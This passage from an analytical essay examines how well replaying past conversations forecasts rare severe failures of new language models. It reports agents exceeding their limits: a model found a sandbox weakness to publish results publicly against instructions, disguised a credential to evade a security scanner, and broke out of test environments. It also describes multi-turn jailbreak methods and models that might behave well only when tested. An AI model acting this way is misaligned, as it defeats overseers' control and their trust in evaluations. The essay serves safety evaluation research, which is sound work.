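| 700,000 | Ten cases of each new kind, with up to ten kinds | 1 in 35,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 95% chance of at least one case | 1 in 330,000 |

The assumption of at most ten new kinds is doubtful for severe failures. Suppose a model had 1,000 kinds of severe failure, each occurring once in 10 million responses. Together they would occur once in 10,000 responses, so a replay of a million responses would contain about 100 of them. Nearly all would be the only example of their kind, and an audit that needs ten similar cases could miss every one. An auditor who investigated each alarming response individually would do much better.

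Conventional software can also have many rare faults. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### How little a forecast near the limit rests on

Estimating a rate takes more cases than noticing a failure. The extremism forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 4.6. If the replay sample held about 200,000 responses, the forecast rested on about two flagged responses. (With the half case that the researchers add, 2.5 in 200,000 is 1.25 per 100,000.)

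With two cases in a sample of 200,000, the exact 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.12 to 3.6 per 100,000, a 30-fold range. The real rate, 4.6 per 100,000, is a little above that interval. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain nine cases on average, and two or fewer only about once in 200 tries. Sampling noise and differences between the simulation and real use probably both contributed to the error.

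Noise also weakens one of the study's better results, the simulation's 12 correct predictions of large rises and falls. Three of the 12 were for extremism. If each sample held about 200,000 responses, the simulated rates for these three correspond to counts of one case versus two, three versus two, and one versus two. Labelling a single response differently would have turned any one of these predictions into a tie.

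The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, which is more than sampling noise can explain. The forecast would have rested on about three cases, giving an interval of 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, whereas a simulation that reproduced the real rate would have produced about 70 cases. Drawing more samples would have narrowed the interval without correcting the error.

A developer needs about 25 cases to estimate a failure's rate within a factor of 1.5 in either direction with 95% confidence. If the failure occurs once in 10 million responses, that takes about 250 million responses. A count of zero can be especially misleading. With no cases in a sample of 200,000, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 per 100,000, which is six times the study's adjusted forecast when it finds no cases.

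### Grader errors

These calculations assume that the grader makes no mistakes. If it catches only a share s of the real cases, the chance of finding nothing is e^(−Nsp), as if the failure occurred at rate sp instead of p. In OpenAI's example, a grader that catches half the cases raises the necessary sample from 30 million to 60 million, and one that catches a tenth raises it to 300 million.

False alarms cause a different problem. Imagine ten million responses with one real failure, and a grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it also catches the real failure, only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. In general, if f is the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

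sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about as low as the failure rate itself.

If the developer counted every flag as a failure, it would forecast a rate of about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times too high. The same grader would produce nearly the same number of false alarms after release, so the forecast would look accurate. If the new model failed this way ten times as often, the count would rise only from about 1,001 to 1,010. Random variation of about 30 in the number of false alarms would hide the increase.

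A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too pessimistic. The extremism grader flagged 0.8 of every 100,000 real GPT-5.2 responses, so its false-alarm rate there was at most about 1 in 125,000. But even at that rate, ten million responses could produce 80 false alarms for one real case. Williams and colleagues don't report error rates for their graders.

Checking 1,000 flags by hand at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, which a large developer can manage before a major release. False alarms therefore add a lot of work, but reviewers can still find a severe failure if they recognise it.

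A second automated grader would be a cheaper solution. If it cleared 99 out of 100 harmless responses, and its mistakes were independent of the first grader's, only ten false alarms would remain. However, the mistakes would probably not be independent. If one grader flags a passage from a crime novel as a murder plan, another may well do the same, especially if both run on the same model.

Software engineers once hoped to make programs very reliable in a similar way, by having separate teams write versions that would then vote. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs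 are harder than others, so one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard and that another version will fail on it too. Graders are likely to fail together on ambiguous conversations for the same reason.

### How many events a rare failure would cause

Users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or 29,000 a second, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. The table uses this volume and assumes one response per message.

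| Failure rate per response | Events at 2.5 billion responses a day | Replayed responses needed for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 12,500 a day | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 250 a day | 30 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.5 a day | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1 trillion | One every 400 days | 3 trillion |

A failure that a million-response replay would miss nine times out of ten would happen about every six minutes if the new model handled all of ChatGPT's traffic. If each case gave someone real help with a mass killing, even one a year would be too many. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once a year, a developer would need about 2.7 trillion responses without a failure, or three years of that traffic.

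Today's volume is probably higher. UNU counted over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and the Albanian-language page Mesazhi's *Sa njerëz e shfrytëzojnë ChatGPT gjatë javës?* reports that OpenAI announced more than 1.2 billion at its 2026 developer conference. At the same number of messages per user, the total would be about 4.3 billion a day. Individual use also seems to grow. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than when they started.

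These figures show the scale of the problem but are not forecasts. ChatGPT's traffic is split among several models, and a rate measured on part of it may not hold for the rest.

### Earlier versions of the problem

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight software that was allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testing a single copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

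Requirements this strict are not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system has one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They also calculate that an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give even odds that the system will run for at least another t hours without one. By the same reasoning, after a million replayed responses without a failure, the observer should give even odds of a failure within the next million, which would take about 35 seconds at 29,000 messages a second.

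A developer usually has some evidence about a system already, from training, other tests and earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence counts, but find that it must be extremely strong to support a claim of much higher reliability than the testing alone can show. After testing a system for only a thousand hours, one can believe that it will probably run for a million without failing only if one essentially believed that before the test.

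A good track record doesn't add much assurance either. Suppose each use of a development method has the same unknown chance of success, and an observer again starts with no opinion about that chance. After n successes in n uses, the expected chance of success on the next use is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer with four safe releases, that is five in six. Nobody would accept the remaining one-in-six chance of catastrophe, so the assurance would have to come from something other than the track record.

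The developer also has to start the calculation again whenever the system changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce a worse one, so evidence from before the fix no longer fully applies. If a developer replays 20 million conversations, finds one severe failure and retrains the model to remove it, the developer needs a fresh sample from the retrained model, because the 20 million responses came from the earlier one.

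*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, is the best-known application of the rule of three to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate like this to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

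Replay has a large advantage over these tests because it doesn't have to run in real time. Butler and Finelli's flight software receives ten inputs a second for hours, and each test takes as long as the flight. They note that testing would be feasible for a system that receives few inputs in use and can process them quickly in a test. If the system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, they put the expected test time at 16 days. A developer can generate millions of replayed responses in parallel, so cost limits the sample more than time does.

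Suppose that generating and grading a response costs one cent. Searching for a failure that occurs once in 10 million responses would take thirty million responses and cost $300,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. A failure this rare is beyond the reach of the published study, but a determined developer could search for it. At a failure rate of 1 in a trillion, the same search would cost $30 billion and require more conversations than ChatGPT receives in three years.

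### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula (1 − p)^N holds even if nearly all the risk comes from a few users, as long as the developer draws conversations at random from a very large pool. Each draw then has the same average chance p of producing a failure. The upper bound holds for that pool, but it may not hold for the traffic that the new model will receive.

Harmful requests can come in bursts, so whether a representative sample contains any failures can depend on the period it covers. Suppose someone posts a new jailbreak on a forum and 50,000 people each use it successfully once, all on the same day, before the developer blocks it. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the failure rate that day is 1 in 50,000, and a sample of 200,000 responses from that day would contain about four cases. Averaged over the year, the rate is about 1 in 18 million, and a sample of the same size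 spread over the year would have only about a 1% chance of containing one. A sample taken entirely from the previous month would contain none.

Littlewood and Strigini similarly warn that software's reliability depends on who uses it, and that a prediction holds only if the test inputs are statistically representative of real use. Butler and Finelli's formula assumes a constant failure probability, and they say the problem becomes even harder if this probability changes over time. In the forecast study, rates of misbehaviour varied considerably from week to week.

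Independence also fails if a developer enlarges the sample by replaying each prefix many times. Generating 50 responses to each of 200,000 prefixes would give 10 million responses. If every prefix had the same 1 in 10 million chance of producing the failure, this would work as well as 10 million separate conversations, with a 63% chance of finding at least one case. But suppose the failure occurs in every conversation of one specific kind and in no others, and only 1 in 10 million conversations is of that kind. The chance that the 200,000 prefixes include one is 2%, and generating more responses to the same prefixes can't raise it.

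A developer might try to avoid needing enormous samples by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. For example, if a model complies with 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests and an output filter misses 1 in 10,000 harmful responses, multiplying gives a failure rate of 1 in 10 million. This is correct only if the two fail independently. If an attacker's disguised wording tends to get past both, the filter might miss 1 in 10 of the harmful responses the model produces, and the real rate would be 1 in 10,000.

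Butler and Finelli show why ordinary testing can't settle whether failures are independent. In one of their examples, two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, so independent failures would coincide about once in ten billion hours. If they actually coincided once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would most likely produce no coincidences, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the failures were independent. The only direct check is to measure how often the safeguards fail together, which again takes about 30 million dangerous requests for a claimed rate of 1 in 10 million.

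## Which severe failures are absent from past conversations, however many are replayed?

Replaying more past conversations gives a more precise estimate of how a candidate model responds to the messages people sent to an older model, but no information about messages that nobody sent. People may use a new model differently, and some severe failures happen only in response to requests they never made to the old one.

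Suppose a share w of the traffic after release consists of kinds of conversation that the old traffic lacked. The real failure rate is then

real rate = (1 − w) × r_old + w × r_new

where r_old is the candidate's failure rate in familiar kinds of conversation and r_new is its rate in the new kinds. Even with perfect graders and a perfect test environment, a growing replay only gets closer to r_old. If r_old is zero, w is 1% and r_new is 1 in 1,000, the real rate is 1 in 100,000. That would be 25,000 failures a day at 2.5 billion responses, and a replay of any size would find none of them. The upper bound from the rule of three applies only to r_old.

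Replaying past conversations can reveal new behaviour by the model, such as calculator hacking, but it can't reveal new behaviour by users or a harm that requires several new responses in a row.

### Attackers who adapt to the new model

Suppose a man asks GPT-5.2 to help him plan a violent attack. The model refuses, so he presents the plan as a scene in a novel, gets a second refusal and gives up. Before a new model is released, a replay can test it on both messages, and it may refuse both. After the release, the man can try again, rewording his request after each refusal, and perhaps find a version that works. No past conversation contains that version, because he wrote it in response to the new model's refusals.

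Models often do much worse when an attacker can respond to them. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks over several turns. The attacks' success rate against GPT-5.4 rose about ninefold, from low single digits with single prompts to nearly 25% over several turns. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from about 18% to 73%. Against Anthropic's Claude models, it rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%.

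Amazon's three Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Nova 2 Lite, for example, failed fairly often on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models over several turns, about 8%. Developers therefore can't estimate a model's multi-turn failure rate by multiplying its single-prompt rate by a standard factor.

Unlike Cisco's single prompts, a replayed prefix may contain several rounds of pressure, but the user aimed that pressure at the older model. If the older model objected that a request was illegal, the user's next message may argue about the law, even though the candidate might have objected to something else.

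Agents are vulnerable to the same approach. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL built an automated attacker called STING, which splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests and adapts them during the conversation. Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* that they tried it on 176 harmful tasks, and some models completed about twice as many as in existing single-prompt tests.

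*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported an even larger difference. People who had several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that held automated single-turn attacks to single-digit success rates. Because the multi-turn attackers were people and the single-turn attackers were programs, the comparison doesn't show how much the extra turns mattered.

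### New tools and products

A model's affordances are the things it can do in its setting, such as browse, run code or send messages. When a developer adds one, users start making requests that would have been pointless before.

Meta, for example, gave an AI support assistant some power over access to Instagram accounts. According to Petersen, Meta has admitted that attackers used simple social engineering, with no malicious code, to trick the assistant into granting them unauthorised access. An ordinary chatbot can't hand over an account, so attackers have little reason to ask it to, and its logs would be of little use for estimating how often the support assistant would grant unauthorised access.

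A developer can give the candidate its new tools during a replay to see whether it misuses them on old requests, for instance by emailing a confidential contract to the wrong person when the user only wanted a summary. The sample would still lack the people who come to the product because of the new tools, including those who want to abuse them. A model that deliberately waits for such an opportunity would be even harder to catch.

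Besides new tools, Williams and colleagues list other sources of change: new applications, world events, seasonal patterns, and privacy changes that alter which conversations a developer may replay.

### Conversations outside the sample

A developer may already have records of severe misuse in traffic that it does not replay. The main forecast study, for example, did not include Codex sessions, Temporary Chats or file attachments.

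*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025. Suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and the model carried out most of the operation on its own. By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminal groups and hacktivists running similar campaigns.

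A replay of ordinary ChatGPT conversations is unlikely to include anything like an attempt to break into thirty organisations. Williams and colleagues also replayed coding sessions separately, but these came from OpenAI's employees, who have little reason to attempt such an attack.

Attached files can also contain the dangerous part of a request. If a user uploads a photo of a half-built weapon and asks why it doesn't work, the harm depends on the photo. A replay that skips every conversation with an attached file never tests the candidate on such requests.

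People who intend harm may be especially common in the excluded traffic, since someone planning a crime has a reason to choose a Temporary Chat. If the excluded traffic made up half of all messages but contained nine-tenths of the requests for help with attacks, the rate of such requests in the other half would be a fifth of the overall rate. A larger sample from that half would have the same bias, and the check after release wouldn't reveal it because OpenAI applied the same filters to the real traffic.

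Better monitoring can fill some of this gap. Zhang and colleagues had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding, and they say this revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had not identified. A developer could replay such cases with its next model. But it would be testing attacks that someone had already tried, and it couldn't include conversations it had promised not to use.

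### Harm that builds over a conversation

OpenAI limited Deployment Simulation to single responses after preliminary experiments with several turns showed little benefit. Anthropic instead recommends testing whole conversations. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation supporting it.

Anthropic argues against single-prompt tests on the grounds that people extract harmful information gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

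Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a romance scam, in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. In Anthropic's simulations, another AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

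This scoring rule alone makes the same behaviour look worse than a count of single responses does. If a model had an independent 1% chance of responding badly at each turn, 99% of its responses would be acceptable, but it would fail about 18% of 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰). The more serious problem for replay is that turns are often not independent. For example, a model that has already helped with the first steps of a scam may be more willing to help with the next.

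Replay can't show how the candidate behaves after a series of its own answers, because the prefix contains the older model's answers. Suppose the older model flagged a possible romance scam at the third message and the user left. The candidate might have kept helping for ten more messages and written the scammer's letters to his victims, but the log has no fourth message to replay.

In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, two Claude models scored almost the same on single messages but 30 percentage points apart in longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, and the older Claude Opus 4.1 to 97.2%. In multi-turn tests, the scores were 86% and 56%.

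Anthropic also had the models continue older conversations partway through, which is close to replay. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these and Opus 4.1 in 36%. The scenarios differed between tests, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, continuing a fixed conversation can expose problems that arise in long conversations, if the developer picks enough difficult ones. A random sample of ordinary traffic would contain few of them.

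OpenAI's finding and Anthropic's argument are compatible. OpenAI wanted accurate average rates for fairly common behaviours, and a failure that develops in one conversation in 10,000 would hardly affect those rates. Williams and colleagues give no figures for their multi-turn experiments, and OpenAI says simulating more turns may be important for making the method more realistic. Anthropic's method can follow a harm as it develops, but it relies on simulated users, who were more cooperative than real people in the τ-bench comparison.

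### Failures that take hours

Some agents now work for hours or days without human involvement. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company gave its staff limited access to such a model. The model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry.

In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool, but it instead followed the contest's rules, which were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published the results. Earlier models had given up on this step.

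In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

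OpenAI reports that its "existing pre-deployment evaluations" had not captured the failures. It does not say whether those evaluations included replay, so the incidents are not evidence that replay missed these failures.

Such failures would probably be hard to find through replay. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, so their recorded sessions contain little of what a more persistent model would do next. A candidate model could continue from that point in a replay, but it would be probing a simulated environment, which might not have the same weakness as the real one. Staff are also likely to give a long-running model larger, more open-ended tasks than they gave its predecessors.

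OpenAI paused access after the incidents and built new evaluations from them. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause it. The company then replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

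Replay was useful here because the failures were already on record, but the model did not always repeat them, partly because its behaviour varies and partly because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

### Several agents acting together

When agents work in a group, each one's input includes what the others have written. Suppose a company runs 100 agents on the old model and then switches all of them to the candidate. Replaying the recorded sessions one at a time would put a single new agent among 99 old ones, whose messages are fixed. If the new agent proposed that they all use a stolen password, the old agents could not agree, object or warn anyone. To find out what 100 new agents would do together, the developer would have to simulate the whole group.

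Severe failures involving more than one agent have already happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* refers to OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data.

Agents can also influence each other without belonging to the same group. After OpenAI's long-running model published its contest results on GitHub, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 found them while another company was testing it on the same contest. Opus 4.7 used them in its own entry and credited the source. This was harmless, but no earlier session could have contained those results. If one agent published a way to break into a common type of server, agents from other developers could pick it up the same way.

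### How much accuracy do old conversations cost?

WildChat provides a test of how badly outdated conversations affect a forecast. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when its users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of them, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last response, and compared the resulting rates with those in real traffic. The average error was 2.44×, against 1.75× for forecasts based on recent OpenAI traffic. (Both figures are means, and large errors pull a mean above the median.)

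This loss is surprisingly small for conversations that were two to three years out of date. Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. It was less useful for comparing models, correctly predicting which of two would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37× larger in the six categories they consider most relevant to agentic tasks, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, than in the others. This can't describe a typical forecast, because they also report an average error of 3.6× across all eight misalignment categories, including these six. A few extreme misses probably account for most of the 37× figure.

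Even so, large errors are likely here. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% contained only a greeting. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is far less common than in Codex, so the results don't show how well old chats would predict a coding agent's behaviour.

Some of the additional error on WildChat could also come from differences between its users and ChatGPT's, rather than from the age of the conversations. WildChat's users got free access to a chatbot in exchange for letting the researchers publish their conversations. They may have avoided sensitive subjects, and they may differ from ChatGPT's users in other ways.

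One result suggests that ordinary conversations may also contain information about severe failures. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge how often each model misbehaved. They compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial multi-turn conversations that test for high-stakes misbehaviour. For the 11 models with both scores, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

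Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary conversations may reflect a general tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations, or common, minor failures may largely determine Petri's overall scores. They don't know which is right. Under either explanation, the agreement concerns only the order of the models, so a model could rank first on both lists and still have a severe failure that neither test reveals.

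The obvious remedy for outdated prefixes is to use recent traffic, which worked fairly well in the forecast study. For GPT-5.4, the old prefixes alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5×. Newer data might have reduced this error, since the GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026, nearly six weeks before the GPT-5.4 measurements began.

This is good evidence that people's requests changed little enough for replay to forecast familiar misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence about attackers. The measurements stopped three weeks after GPT-5.4's release, when people had had little time to learn its weaknesses, and covered only traffic OpenAI had not filtered out. Each category also combined minor and severe cases, so a new kind of catastrophic request could have appeared without noticeably changing the total.

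Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their results after a step change in what a model can do. They suggest that future versions of their method could estimate tail risks by oversampling conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the bias. But they add that this wouldn't be enough if a new affordance creates a risk that the old conversations don't bring out, because reweighting can't recover a type of conversation that isn't in the sample.

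## Can replay expose a model that misbehaves only when it could do real harm?

A test predicts how a model will behave after release only if the model behaves the same way in the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test, threatens this because the model may then behave differently. Replay has an advantage here because its prompts come from real conversations.

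### Three measures on GPT-5.2

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measures how large this advantage is. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations, its replays of those conversations, and its transcripts from traditional tests. The traditional tests measured capability in mathematics and programming, or checked for scheming (covertly working against what users or developers want) or reward hacking.

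For the first measure, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as real traffic or a test. This shows whether the model can tell the two apart when asked. For the second, a grader checked whether GPT-5.2 had stated in its chain of thought that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

The third measure is "metagaming", which Schoen and Nitishinskaya define in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) as reasoning about feedback or monitoring that lies outside the story of the task. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test. For example, it may follow an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying.

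| GPT-5.2 transcripts | Judged a test when asked | Stated it was in an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

On all three measures, replay is far closer to real traffic than the alignment tests. The real conversations that the detector mistook for tests mostly came from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. In the traditional tests, the detector relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

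*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted statements as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and prompted detection as probably closer to an upper bound. The bounds can be very far apart. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, GPT-5.2 never stated that it was in an alignment test, yet the detector recognised over 99% of the transcripts. Nearly all the statements behind the 26.8% came from one test, which gave the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation.

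Because GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, the earlier answers in each prefix were also its own. A new candidate sees an older model's answers, which might seem out of place. The GPT-5.4 results are reassuring here, since that forecast also used GPT-5.2's conversations. The forecast rate at which GPT-5.4 would say it was being evaluated was 2.7 per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 2.2, down from 10.3 for GPT-5.2.

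Other developers can use the same comparison to check traditional tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that Beam mentions being tested about as often in its safety tests as in real traffic, except in jailbreak tests, where it sometimes points out that the user is attempting a jailbreak. This may help it resist.

### Does awareness change what models do?

In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn described an experiment that his organisation, Apollo Research, ran with OpenAI. The model took covert actions more often when the researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. The effect was clear but partial, so other things also influenced the model.

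*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found a similar pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the researchers saw no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, but guessed that it was probably expected to pour a liquid as instructed, and poured it.

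Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reports that when researchers reworded test prompts to resemble real use, deception fell by about 25% and honesty rose by about 13%. A developer therefore can't assume that the real failure rate is always higher than the measured one. Replaying ordinary chats largely avoids the problem because it gives the model few signs of a test.

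### The safe-to-dangerous shift

A more serious problem is a model that misbehaves only in the rare cases where it could do real harm. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, a post on the forum LessWrong, addresses this possibility with a four-step argument.

1. A developer must be able to run a test safely, so it has to limit the harm that an untrusted model can do during the test.
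2. A real opportunity for grave harm has no such limit. If the model takes it, the harm happens.
3. A capable model could use this difference to tell at least some real opportunities from tests.
4. A model inclined to do harm could therefore behave well in every test and still do harm after release.

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI agent to help run its grid. The developer tests the agent on a simulated grid, where a wrong command can't cut off anyone's power. If the agent can tell the simulation from the real grid, its good behaviour in the simulation is weak evidence of how it would behave on the real one.

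The argument does not claim that any model has such an inclination. It claims that passing tests can't rule one out, which Bayes' rule makes precise:

odds after the tests = odds before × P(passes | harmful) / P(passes | harmless)

Suppose a developer starts with a 1% suspicion that its model is harmful, meaning that it would misbehave given a real opportunity. If harmful and harmless models would both certainly pass the tests, even a million clean responses would leave the suspicion at 1%. If the tests were realistic enough to catch a harmful model nine times out of ten, passing them would reduce the suspicion to about 0.1%.

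*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* argues that a harmful model needs to recognise only a few real opportunities with confidence, an ability the post calls deployment awareness, if it behaves well the rest of the time. Such a model would not have to recognise every test. A model that misbehaved whenever it failed to notice a test would be much easier to catch, because a single unnoticed test could expose it.

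### Why realistic chats are not enough

Most conversations with a chatbot offer no opportunity for grave harm. If someone asks for a soup recipe, a harmful model and a harmless one can both provide it. Matching awareness rates on such conversations are therefore very weak evidence of what a model would do if it had the opportunity to cause grave harm.

If one conversation in 10 million offers a real opportunity to do harm, the 300,000 real conversations that Williams and colleagues used to measure detection would contain 0.03 such cases on average. Even if the model recognised every such case as real, the detector would still have flagged about 5% of real and replayed traffic.

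The argument is weaker when the harm lies entirely in the text of an answer. If a user asks for help planning a killing, the developer makes the replay safe by never showing anyone the new answer. The conversation need not reveal this, so the model may be unable to tell the replay from the original. Replay could then expose the failure if the sample contains a request that triggers it.

Agents are different because they do harm through their actions, so a replay has to block dangerous actions or simulate their results. The agent may detect missing or inconsistent results in the sessions where it could do real harm.

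Replay can still expose a harmful agent if a session contains an apparent opportunity and the agent takes it for a real one.

### How well does the argument apply to present models?

The first premise describes what a test should be, but tests are not always safe in practice. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a test environment. This does little to reassure developers, because the remedy is to isolate tests better, which may make them less realistic.

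The third premise depends on how accurately models distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models do this well above chance, but that different models rely on different cues. When a realistic task came with explicit signs of a test, GPT-5.4 more often judged by the task, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often judged by the signs. A change that makes a test convincing to one model may therefore not convince another.

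*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can be much worse at telling tests from real use when the work is ordinary. The researchers had logs of staff at their employer, the UK government's AI Security Institute, using Claude Code. They built a realistic imitation of Claude Code, had models carry out similar tasks in it, and asked the models which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

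When the same imitation presented opportunities to sabotage AI safety research, the models identified the transcripts as tests much more accurately, often giving the high stakes as their reason. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, as opposed to environment-driven awareness, which comes from cues such as fake-looking tool results. Better engineering can reduce environment-driven awareness, but testing high-stakes behaviour requires presenting the model with high stakes.

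They add that when the task itself makes a model suspect a test, this may distort the results only a little if the same tasks occur in real use. A model that suspects a test because the stakes are high should be equally suspicious when the stakes are real, and should behave the same way in both cases.

This is a good reply to much of the evidence about awareness, but it leaves the central question open. The argument needs a comparison between simulated and real opportunities for grave harm, whereas Souly and colleagues compared simulated opportunities with ordinary coding sessions. The needed comparison is hard to make because it would mean giving an untrusted model real opportunities to do harm.

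A developer can also make its tests more realistic, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did with Anthropic's Petri. At each step, a copy of the tested model criticised the simulated scenario and chose the most realistic version of what should happen next. The researchers then showed the model pairs of transcripts, one artificial and one real, and recorded how often it ranked the artificial one as more realistic. If the artificial transcripts were perfectly realistic, this would happen about 50% of the time.

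| Tested model | Standard Petri | With the refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

All four models improved, but the artificial transcripts were still easy to recognise, especially for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The refinement also made conversations drift from the behaviour the researchers wanted to test.

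Even so, the added realism changed the test results. In the standard tests, the harm was often explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the more realistic versions, it sometimes went along with harm that was part of routine work, often after it had identified the problem in its reasoning. Realism is therefore worth adding even if no model is deliberately waiting for an opportunity.

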